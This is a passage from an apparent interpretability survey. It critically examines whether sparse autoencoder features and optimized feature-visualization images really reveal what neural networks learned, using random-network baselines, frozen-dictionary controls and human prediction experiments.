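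Researchers often replace a network's real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much worse the network then predicts the next token. This measure is not meaningful for comparing a trained network with a random one, because the random network predicts very poorly with or without the replacement.

The noise control helps explain what the auto-interpretability score was measuring. It failed even though all its weights are trained, while the fully re-randomized model did well with no trained weights. In the re-randomized model, the word "papers" enters as the same vector every time, but in the noise control it enters as a different vector each time. A consistent vector for each token seems to be enough for a good average score, even if the network has learned nothing.

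### Features for single words

The features support this reading. In a re-randomized network, one feature's strongest examples were all occurrences of the word "tasks", in two texts about earning cryptocurrency and one about mitochondria. Its description referred to jobs and responsibilities, "often in a professional or organizational context", which made a detector for one word sound like a detector for a concept. Another feature was active on the letters "lat" in both the web address of the *Los Angeles Times* and the name of the Russian writer Dovlatov.

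Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature depends on single tokens. They took the examples on which a feature is most active and computed the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A feature that is active only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

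This measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers combine words into more abstract features. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. But high entropy is not good in itself. The noise control also had consistently high entropy, because its features were active on all sorts of tokens for no describable reason. The most informative features are those with both high entropy and a good description, and in the largest model, only the trained network had many of them. In the random networks, features active on more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

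Entropy is still a rough measure of abstraction. A feature for the letter "e" in any word would have high entropy without being abstract, and a trained network can have single-token features, which have low entropy. Bricken and colleagues found many single-token features in their trained one-layer model when the dictionary was small. They think a small dictionary merges several features, such as "P" at the start of different kinds of words, into one feature for the token, and a larger dictionary separates them again. Entropy scores are therefore comparable only between dictionaries of the same size.

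### How random weights can preserve structure in text

A defender of dictionaries can reply that the features in a random network are real. Suppose that the inputs already have the form that superposition predicts, so that an input x equals Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z is a list of strengths, mostly zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

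The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same, so they are just as sparse. A dictionary trained on the output could correctly recover them, even though their structure came from the text and not from training the network.

Real layers also apply functions such as the ReLU, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with two layers. When they fed these networks Gaussian noise, which has no sparse structure, a dictionary could describe the outputs almost as sparsely as it described the outputs for structured inputs. They also tested word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. A dictionary could rebuild these with fewer active features after they passed through a random network than before. Random networks may therefore also create some of the apparent sparsity themselves. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect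 or the earlier one matters more in a full transformer.

A dictionary can describe a random network correctly and still reveal nothing about training. That may not matter to someone who wants to know which words are in the input. But single-word features raise the score as easily as features for learned concepts do, so the score can't reliably show what a network learned about deception.

### A small model and a game of chess

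Some earlier controls had given better results for dictionaries. In a 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their arrangement, and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or of text in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible descriptions for them. From this inspection, they concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. According to Heap and colleagues, the study's auto-interpretability scores also separated the trained model from the random one.

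In both studies, dictionaries found many features for single tokens in random networks. The studies differ on whether the average score distinguishes a random network from a trained one. Model size is one likely reason, since Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, and a narrower gap between trained and random versions of larger ones. The scoring method may also matter. Bricken and colleagues asked for predictions of how strongly a feature is active, across its whole range, which is harder than the task Heap and colleagues used, recognizing correctly marked tokens. Bricken and colleagues also studied the units inside a layer, while Heap and colleagues studied the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward from the input.

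Trained and random networks were easier to tell apart in chess. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are rare in the text and their rarity corresponds to their meaning. A useful chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, need not be rare.

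Chess records and ordinary text also differ in how much can be read from the current token. Whether a knight stands on f3 depends on the whole sequence of moves so far, so a network has to work it out, which random weights are unlikely to do. In ordinary text, much of what a dictionary feature describes is visible in the current word. A control with a random network is therefore most informative for concepts that can't be read from the current token alone.

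### A partly random dictionary on a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues kept the network intact and randomized the dictionary. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features, trained on 500 million tokens. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained three baselines with the same data and settings:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder and the bias terms can learn.
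- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights. Training can adjust the threshold for each feature and the direction it writes, but not the pattern the feature looks for.
- The soft-frozen decoder has directions that start out random and can move only a limited distance. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which means an angle of at most 37 degrees.

The experimenters compared the baselines with ordinary dictionaries on four measures, including explained variance, auto-interpretability and sparse probing. The auto-interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can tell from a feature's description whether each of 100 passages activates the feature. Half of them do, so guessing gives 0.5. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature predicts a labelled concept, such as a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic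 of a news story. The experimenter picks the feature whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a simple classifier on it.

The last measure, causal editing, tests whether changing features changes one fact without affecting others. The experimenter runs "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the dictionary and uses a trained mask to select which of Tokyo's feature values to copy into Paris. If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

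The abstract reports that the baselines match trained dictionaries, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder. The table shows the other measures for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active features, averaged over three training runs.

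| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained dictionary on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one feature but does much worse on editing. The frozen encoder does worse than the trained dictionary on all measures, and only about 30 per cent of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

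The editing scores should also be measured from 0.5, the average score for an edit that changed nothing, since it would get 0 for the intended fact and about 1 for the others. The trained dictionary scores 0.22 above that level and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained dictionary scores 0.512 and the baselines score between 0.491 and 0.509. The baselines match the trained dictionary there, but it hardly edits anything, so the match provides little evidence about random directions.

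### How random are the baselines?

The baselines are still partly trained. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen-decoder baselines, the encoder is free to learn, so features may be active on sensible things even though their directions are random. Good scores on these two measures therefore show that the measures do not test the directions, but they do not show that random features are interpretable. The frozen-encoder baseline is a better control for that. It scored worse than the trained dictionary, but its probing accuracy of 0.638 is still about three fifths of the way from guessing to the trained dictionary's accuracy.

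The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting direction lying within the permitted angle of a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in so large a space random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. An exact match is therefore out of reach, but a partial one is not. A permitted direction can have the form

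d = 0.8u + 0.6v

where u is the random starting direction and v is any direction perpendicular to it. If v is a true feature, d has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two unrelated directions in this space typically have one of about 0.02. Training can thus tilt every direction a long way towards something useful.

Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to see how much this freedom matters. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a tilt of at most 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Explained variance fell more, from 0.785 to 0.691. Both downstream scores thus fell fairly little under a much stricter limit. But the editing score drops to about 0.56 when the directions are completely fixed, so even the small freedom left under the stricter limit improves editing.

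They chose the baseline because ordinary dictionaries seem to learn in a similar way at first. After 5 per cent of its training, one JumpReLU dictionary already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their starting points. They hypothesize that much of the score comes from selecting well among nearly random directions, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

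Across two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B, the trained dictionaries had significantly higher explained variance than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one feature and in 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, a non-significant gap does not show that the two are equal. The frozen versions do not match the trained ones overall, but many of the gaps are far smaller than one would expect if the scores measured how well a dictionary discovers the network's own features.

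### The advantage of having many candidates

Sparse probing picks the best feature from a very long list, and that alone raises the score. Suppose that no feature has any real connection with a label, so that each measured association is pure chance. In units of its standard error, each association is then roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0. The largest of N independent draws has an expected value of about

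√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 ln N))

where γ ≈ 0.577. For N = 73,728 this comes to 4.73 − 0.40, or about 4.3 standard errors above chance.

With 100 examples, half of them positive, the standard error of an accuracy is 5 percentage points. The best of 73,728 useless features would then score about 72 per cent by chance, while the best of 512 useless neurons, at 3.0 standard errors above chance, would score about 65 per cent. A comparison between a large dictionary and a small layer of neurons would therefore favour the dictionary even if every feature and neuron were useless. Real features overlap, so they count as fewer independent candidates, but this lowers the best score only slightly because that score grows slowly with the number of candidates. With a tenth as many, the best feature would still be 3.8 standard errors above chance, at about 69 per cent.

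Testing the chosen feature on new examples removes this illusion, because a chance match does not repeat. A large dictionary has a second advantage that remains on new examples. If a trained network represents a concept along some direction, random directions have small but real similarities with it. The closest of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.09 and would pick up a trace of the concept in new text. The trace can be stronger because real activations vary much more along some directions than others.

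Korznikov and colleagues also argue, without the calculation, that dictionary size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of tens of thousands of features will inevitably correlate with a concept. A fair comparison, like theirs, gives the random baseline as many features to choose from as the trained dictionary has. The mask in causal editing can be affected similarly, because training chooses it from the same long list of features.

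### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so the dictionaries had the correct size and sparsity. For each true feature, they checked whether the closest direction in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

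In one version, all the true features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries (Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. The data therefore contained enough information to identify the features, but the other three designs learned different directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter limit on the number of active features.

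In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

The distribution of frequencies explains part of this. The logarithm of each feature's frequency was uniform over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common 8 per cent of features account for

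1 − 10^(−0.08 × 4.3) ≈ 0.55

or 55 per cent of all feature activity. A dictionary that finds only these is already more than halfway to a good reconstruction, and can approximate the rest with mixtures. Explained variance rewards common features, while a user who is looking for a rare and dangerous one needs the other end of the list.

The experiment's results depend on its settings. Heap and colleagues ran an easier version, with 512 true features in 256 dimensions and about 5 active at a time, and a standard SAE recovered the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was set suitably. The harder version has a more realistic ratio of features to dimensions, but its features occur independently, unlike those of language. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a separate benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. Its advantage did not carry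 over to real activations from Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK were as competitive as frozen versions of the other designs.

### What the scores fail to establish

Both studies criticize the scores but leave open that some dictionaries do find learned features. Heap and colleagues accept that dictionaries of trained models capture more than those of random ones, and their entropy measure supports this. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". In the 2018 saliency tests, by contrast, a guided backpropagation picture that survives the scrambling of the top layers is itself the faulty explanation. But two dictionaries with the same average score may still have very different features, as those for "tasks" and for more abstract concepts are.

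One might also defend dictionaries by arguing that groups of features, rather than single features, may carry the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues partly tested this by letting the probe use five features. The trained dictionaries' lead grew, but the best frozen baseline was only 3.0 to 7.9 per cent behind, depending on the model and layer. Korznikov and colleagues add that this defence would not help most users, who label and steer features one at a time.

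The same doubt applies to networks that process images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random dictionaries on CLIP, a network that links pictures with text, by looking at images that activate each feature to different degrees. Some trained features showed clearer concepts than the random ones at two of the four layers, but many were just as ambiguous at the other two.

They advise training all three frozen baselines alongside any new design, repeating the training where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. A wide margin over the baselines is better evidence for a dictionary than a high score alone.

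### Controls in late 2026

Some researchers have since built such controls into studies that use dictionaries for a task. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, tried to find the counterpart of an item in another formal system, for example the same theorem in two proof languages. They ran each item through Gemma-2-9B and a dictionary of 131,072 features, then compared the lists of active features. Features that are active on many items count for little, because their weight is

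log(N / (1 + n))

where n is the number of items that activate the feature and N is the number of all items. Without this weighting, a feature for "mathematical or programming notation" dominated nearly every comparison. With it, a Chinese term for "fee" found its English counterpart through a feature for fees and payments.

Yang and colleagues compared the learned dictionary with a control of the same size that had random encoder directions and about the same average number of active features. They decided in advance how many wins would count as success. The learned dictionary did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other, a task on C# programs. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a score of 1 means the right answer always came first. For matching theorems between the proof languages Lean 4 and Metamath, the learned dictionary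 scored 0.661 and the random one 0.146. The random dictionary also did worse than the network's plain activations on every task.

This gap is much wider than any in the table above, and the task may explain it. Matching uses all the active features at once instead of searching for the one that best fits a label, so a large random dictionary gains nothing from containing a few features that fit by chance. The control was also weaker than the frozen baselines, because no part of it was trained. It used one activation threshold for all features, and 11 per cent of them were never active on the sample that Yang and colleagues used to set that threshold. Without the weighting, even the learned features scored only 0.095 on Metamath, slightly below the random dictionary.

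*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (Neeraj and Sarkar, 2026) applied a harder test to a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Neeraj and Sarkar trained dictionaries on the network's activations and on two controls. One control was an untrained copy of the network, and the other was the real activations with each dimension shuffled separately, which keeps each dimension's values but destroys the relations between dimensions. As with language models, reconstruction did not separate them. The dictionaries left 0.6 to 6.5 per cent of the variance unexplained for the trained network and 0.6 to 3.7 per cent for the untrained one.

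Neeraj and Sarkar then ablated each feature and measured how far the network's output scores moved. A feature passed if it moved them more than random directions of comparable strength did. The first version of the test chose directions evenly from the whole space, and between 9 and 63 per cent of ordinary features passed when only 5 per cent should have. This was probably because the activations vary mostly along a few directions, so an evenly chosen direction misses what the network uses and almost any feature has a larger effect. They replaced these directions with random ones that follow the spread of the real activations, and also required each feature to move the scores more than features from the shuffled control.

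At the later of two layers, 7.5 per cent of the trained network's features passed this stricter test, compared with 0.27 per cent for the untrained network and 0.37 per cent for the shuffled activations. The trained network's features also matched known physical quantities, such as the mass of a jet, more often than those of either control. A careful null model can therefore reveal a difference that does not appear in the usual scores.

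The difference holds for the features as a group, but it does not validate any single feature. Neeraj and Sarkar tested 12,211 features at that layer, so about 600 would pass an exactly calibrated 5 per cent test by chance. They corrected for this and required each feature to affect the output, match a physical quantity and reappear in another training run. None met all three conditions. They estimate that at most one feature would have passed even with unlimited random comparisons. That feature is active mainly on muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron.

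## Do optimized images show how a unit treats ordinary images?

An image made by activation maximization can depend on every weight in a network and still mislead people who use it to learn how a unit responds to photographs. The dependence is hardly in doubt, because each step of the search follows the gradient of the unit's activation. But the image is a single artificial input on which the unit is extremely active, so the unit's response to it may not show how the unit treats ordinary images.

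### From small patches to photographs

Erhan and colleagues first tried the method on small networks trained without labels, using 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes. After each step they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images, so that the search could not raise the unit's activation merely by inflating the pixel values. For a unit in the first layer, the image of fixed norm that excites it most is a copy of its filter. Higher layers have no such formula, and a search could end at a different image from every starting point. To their surprise, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some patterns looked like distorted digits and others like corners, and most excited their own unit much more than other units.

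The agreement disappeared when Erhan and colleagues enlarged the patches to 20 × 20 pixels. They suspected the method had worked only because the smaller images were simple, and doubted that a unit in a high layer would have a simple picture once the images got larger. They hoped convolutional networks would help, and Simonyan and colleagues later applied the method to a convolutional classifier of photographs.

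### Where the noise comes from

An unconstrained search on such a classifier fills the image with fine, high-contrast noise. The unit responds strongly to this image, but a person can recognize little or nothing in it. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that even careful tuning of the step size doesn't prevent this.

One reason is that the objective doesn't reward an image for resembling a photograph. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and every training image has this property. Training therefore does little to constrain how the network responds to images without it, and the search can produce such images. Olah and colleagues see a close relation between these images and adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them.

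Another reason lies in the layers themselves. Many networks use strided convolutions, in which the filter moves more than one pixel at a time. Suppose a filter three pixels wide, with all its weights equal to 1, moves two pixels at a time along a row. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under two positions of the filter, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under only one. If a unit adds up the results, its gradient from pixel 2 to pixel 6 is

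1, 2, 1, 2, 1

Every step of the search adds these stripes to the image, whatever the unit detects. In two dimensions they form a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues think this effect is an important part of the explanation, though they don't claim to understand the noise fully.

### What the regularizers contribute

A regularizer is an extra term or rule that steers the search towards more natural images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several because earlier results were hard to recognize. Olah and colleagues sort the methods in use by 2017 into these families:

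- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They remove noise, but they also weaken real edges.
- Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or resizing the image by a small random amount before each step. Noise that works only at exact pixel positions stops working, while an eye or a wheel still does.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that another model, trained on real photographs, considers realistic or is able to generate.

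For their own images, they used 2,560 steps, with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5 per cent. They also ran the search in a different coordinate system, which slows the growth of fine detail. They could not tell whether changing the coordinates only speeds up the search or also regularizes it further.

So it is hard to tell whether the content of a legible picture comes from the unit or the method. If a learned prior produces a realistic dog, the unit may detect dogs, or it may detect fur and the prior may have supplied the rest of the animal. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this problem with learned priors, and their own method has a milder version of it. To show the variety of inputs that excite a unit, they generate several images at once and add a term that rewards differences between them. This term can introduce unrelated details,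 such as eyes, so an eye in the picture doesn't prove that the unit detects eyes.

Weakening the regularizer doesn't solve this, because the images then drift back towards noise. At the opposite extreme, one can stop optimizing and pick the photographs in the dataset that excite the unit most. Nothing in those is artificial, but dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, and the photographs may not show which of the two matters. This was the main argument for optimization. According to Olah and colleagues, it separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely accompany them. The announcement of their article, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), went further and presented the pictures as showing what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. (GoogLeNet is another name for Inception v1.)

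### Guessing which photograph excites the unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested such claims with a two-choice task. Participants saw nine reference images on which a feature map of Inception v1 was most active and nine on which it was least active. They then picked which of two new photographs strongly activated the same feature map. The reference images were either optimized with the method of Olah and colleagues or photographs from the dataset.

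The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with optimized images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, they were right close to 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Optimized images therefore carry information about how a unit treats photographs, but less than other photographs do. Borowski and colleagues had included the reference photographs only as a simple baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

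A further experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, 72 versus 91 per cent. When each participant saw only one strongly activating reference image, the figures were 65 and 73 per cent. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't.

Published visualizations are often hand-picked, which could make the method look more helpful than it is on average. Borowski and colleagues compared randomly selected feature maps with ones chosen because their visualizations looked interpretable, most of them by Olah and colleagues. Participants were slightly more accurate on the hand-picked feature maps, but the difference was not significant with optimized images (p = 0.18) or with photographs (p = 0.59). Ten participants are too few to rule out a small difference. But photographs helped participants more than optimized images did even on the hand-picked feature maps, so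 an unlucky selection of units can't explain the main result.

The test images are photographs, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as reference images. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to tell people how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good answer for ordinary images, but the experiment does not show which kind of reference image would better predict a unit's activation on an unusual input, such as a drawing.

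### Hiding part of a photograph

If optimized images isolate what causes a unit to activate, they should be especially useful for predicting how its activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy, they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.

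Each of the five conditions had fifty participants recruited online. Those who saw optimized images chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time. The figure was 66 to 67 per cent for those who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Participants who saw no reference images were still right 60 per cent of the time, probably because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gave the correct answer 63 per cent of the time.

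*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a measure for such experiments:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without)

By this measure, the optimized images helped by 7 percentage points and the alternatives by 6 or 7. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low values, since two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. However, the squares can't always cover an eye and leave the rest of the face visible, so a more precise intervention might still reveal an advantage for the optimized images. But dataset photographs should have been at their weakest in this task, and they did about as well as the optimized images, which were supposed to isolate causes.

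### Photographs that are slightly less extreme

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original two-choice task on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The largest network had about 13 times as many weights as Inception v1. Participants were right around 80 per cent of the time with photographs, and photographs helped them more than optimized images did for every network. This held even for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, although its optimized images were clearly more helpful than those of the ordinary version.

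The earlier test photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile, so the more activating photograph still activated the unit more than about 99 in 100 images do. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the references were optimized images, and it also fell sharply when they were photographs. The drop with photographs matters beyond vision because researchers often describe dictionary features from the passages with the highest activations.

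This harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its extreme and something else just below it. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations across the dataset and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group of images at the top. A unit with this distribution could still be active on both cats and cars, but the distribution gives no reason to think that the unit behaves differently at the 99th percentile. More likely, people learn little from a picture of a unit's extreme about its activity even slightly below that extreme.

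### Comparing activations layer by layer

These experiments measure what people can do with the images, so the viewers could be at fault. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined the network instead. They first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading but its accuracy barely changes. They then asked whether unaltered networks also process optimized images differently from photographs.

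Their test uses units in the last layer of Inception v1, where the right answer is known: the unit for "cat" should be active on cats. If an optimized image for this unit shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate much the same units on the way through the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues made ten optimized images for each of ten randomly chosen classes. For every layer they computed the rank correlation between the activations on two images, and placed the result on a scale set by photographs:

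similarity = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s is the average correlation between optimized images and photographs of the same class, s_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and s_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that an optimized image of a cat resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does, and a value of 0 means that the optimized image resembles it no more than a pizza photograph does.

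The similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network. It rose only in the last third, where one would expect some agreement anyway because the search had maximized a unit at the very end of the network. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

A low value in the earliest layers is only weak evidence against the method, since an optimized image may well have unusual edges and colours. Geirhos and colleagues put more weight on the middle layers. Olah and colleagues had described units there for object parts and complex concepts, so a good picture of a cat should activate the units for cat parts.

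Any unusual input might fail such a test, so they repeated it with new baselines from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new pictures of the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within each collection still produced far more similar activations than optimized images and ImageNet photographs did. An ordinary change of dataset is so not enough to explain the result. Optimized images may be much further from the training data than NINCO is, but that would not make them a better guide to how a unit treats photographs.

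Geirhos and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their conclusion that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. It covers one visualization method and the class units of one network, but people mostly visualize units in the middle layers, where nobody knows what a correct visualization would show. The correlation also counts all units in a layer equally, including any that have no influence on the class unit.

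Passing the test would also prove little. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that detects grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in meadows. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the unit does not respond to the cow. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass automatically because they are photographs.

### Knowing only the highest and lowest points

A better regularizer might make optimized images more like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues prove that even a perfect search would leave a gap, because the largest and smallest values of a function say little about the values in between. Their argument has these premises:

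1. An input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function f that assigns each input an activation between 0 and 1.
2. A feature visualization gives the user four things: an input x_min with the lowest activation, an input x_max with the highest, and the two activations f_min and f_max. This is generous, since a real search usually finds only a local maximum.
3. The user may also know what kind of function f is, for example that a neural network computes it, or that it never decreases as the input grows.
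4. The user turns this information into a prediction of f at every input, by any rule whatever.
5. The error of the rule is its largest mistake on any input.

A user who ignores the pictures and always predicts the halfway value, (f_max + f_min)/2, is wrong by at most (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every f of the known kind, another function f′ of the same kind has exactly the same visualization, and the rule is wrong on f′ by at least (f′_max − f′_min)/2.

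Two functions of a single input show why:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so both can have the same visualization. At x = 0.5 the activation is 0 for f₁ and 1 for f₂. A user who predicts 0.5 there is wrong by 0.5 in either case, and any other prediction is wrong by more than that for one of the two. The user can't even tell whether the activation at 0.5 is nearer to the maximum or the minimum, which Geirhos and colleagues prove as a separate theorem. (Each function also has a flat stretch where it stays at its minimum or maximum. Tilting these stretches slightly would make the extremes unique and hardly change the values at 0.5.)

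Both functions are simple. Each is piecewise linear, never decreases, and needs only one ReLU. If they were units in a vision network, f₁ might be active only on a nearly perfect dog's face and f₂ on anything vaguely like a dog, yet the optimized image could be the same for both.

Extra knowledge helps only if it is very restrictive. If the user knows that the slope never exceeds 1, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 over this interval has to be the straight line f(x) = x, so the user can determine the whole function from the visualization. If slopes of 2 are possible, f₁ and f₂ are both allowed again. With more than one input, even knowing that the function is linear may not be enough. For example, with two pixels x₁ and x₂, one unit could compute x₁ and another 1 − x₂. Both output 0 on the image (0, 1) and 1 on the image (1, 0), but on the image (1, 1) the first outputs 1 and the second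 outputs 0.

The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't contradict the 82 per cent accuracy of human participants. People may read the pictures in a way that suits the units they happen to meet. Geirhos and colleagues point out that for every unit on which a way of reading works, there is a possible unit on which it fails, and that viewers have no known way to tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces misleading units, which remains an open question. Its last premise is also demanding, because it counts mistakes on every possible input, and most possible inputs are noise that no camera would produce.

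Much the same argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most. Two functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and still differ at nearby points. Photographs did better than optimized images in the two-choice task, but they don't guarantee an accurate picture of how the unit treats ordinary images either.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and Geirhos and colleagues found some preliminary support for this. For 84 units of Inception v1, they measured how sharply the gradient turned during the first steps of a search that started from a photograph. People understood a unit better when its gradient turned less (a rank correlation of −0.36). A measure of how straight the whole path was showed no such relation.

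### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

The makers of these images did not recommend relying on them alone. Olah and colleagues concluded in their 2017 article that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". A few months later, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* stated that the earlier work had not shown how neurons connect to what the network does in practice, and it combined the images with other methods.

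An example in the 2017 article shows that Olah and colleagues intended people to use optimized images to form hypotheses, then test those hypotheses against photographs. The optimized image for one unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they generated several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, so they revised their guess from dog heads to fur. Photographs that activate the unit broadly confirmed this guess, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

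Geirhos and colleagues endorse this division of labour. They advise using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it, and combining them with photographs from the dataset. Showing people both kinds of image does not seem to be enough. In the occlusion experiment, a mixture of five photographs and four optimized images helped participants no more than either kind alone. But participants could only look at the images they were given, whereas Olah and colleagues formed a guess about the fur unit and then searched for photographs that might prove it wrong. Such a search can also include photographs that activate the unit only moderately, which a search for maximum activation never finds.

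## Are the examples shown for a dictionary feature typical of it?

The choice of which features to show, or which examples to show for each, can make a dictionary look better than it is. Readers usually see a feature as a short name above a handful of text passages. Whoever presents the feature has picked it from the thousands in the dictionary, and has usually picked the passages on which it is most active.

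### One neuron with several meanings

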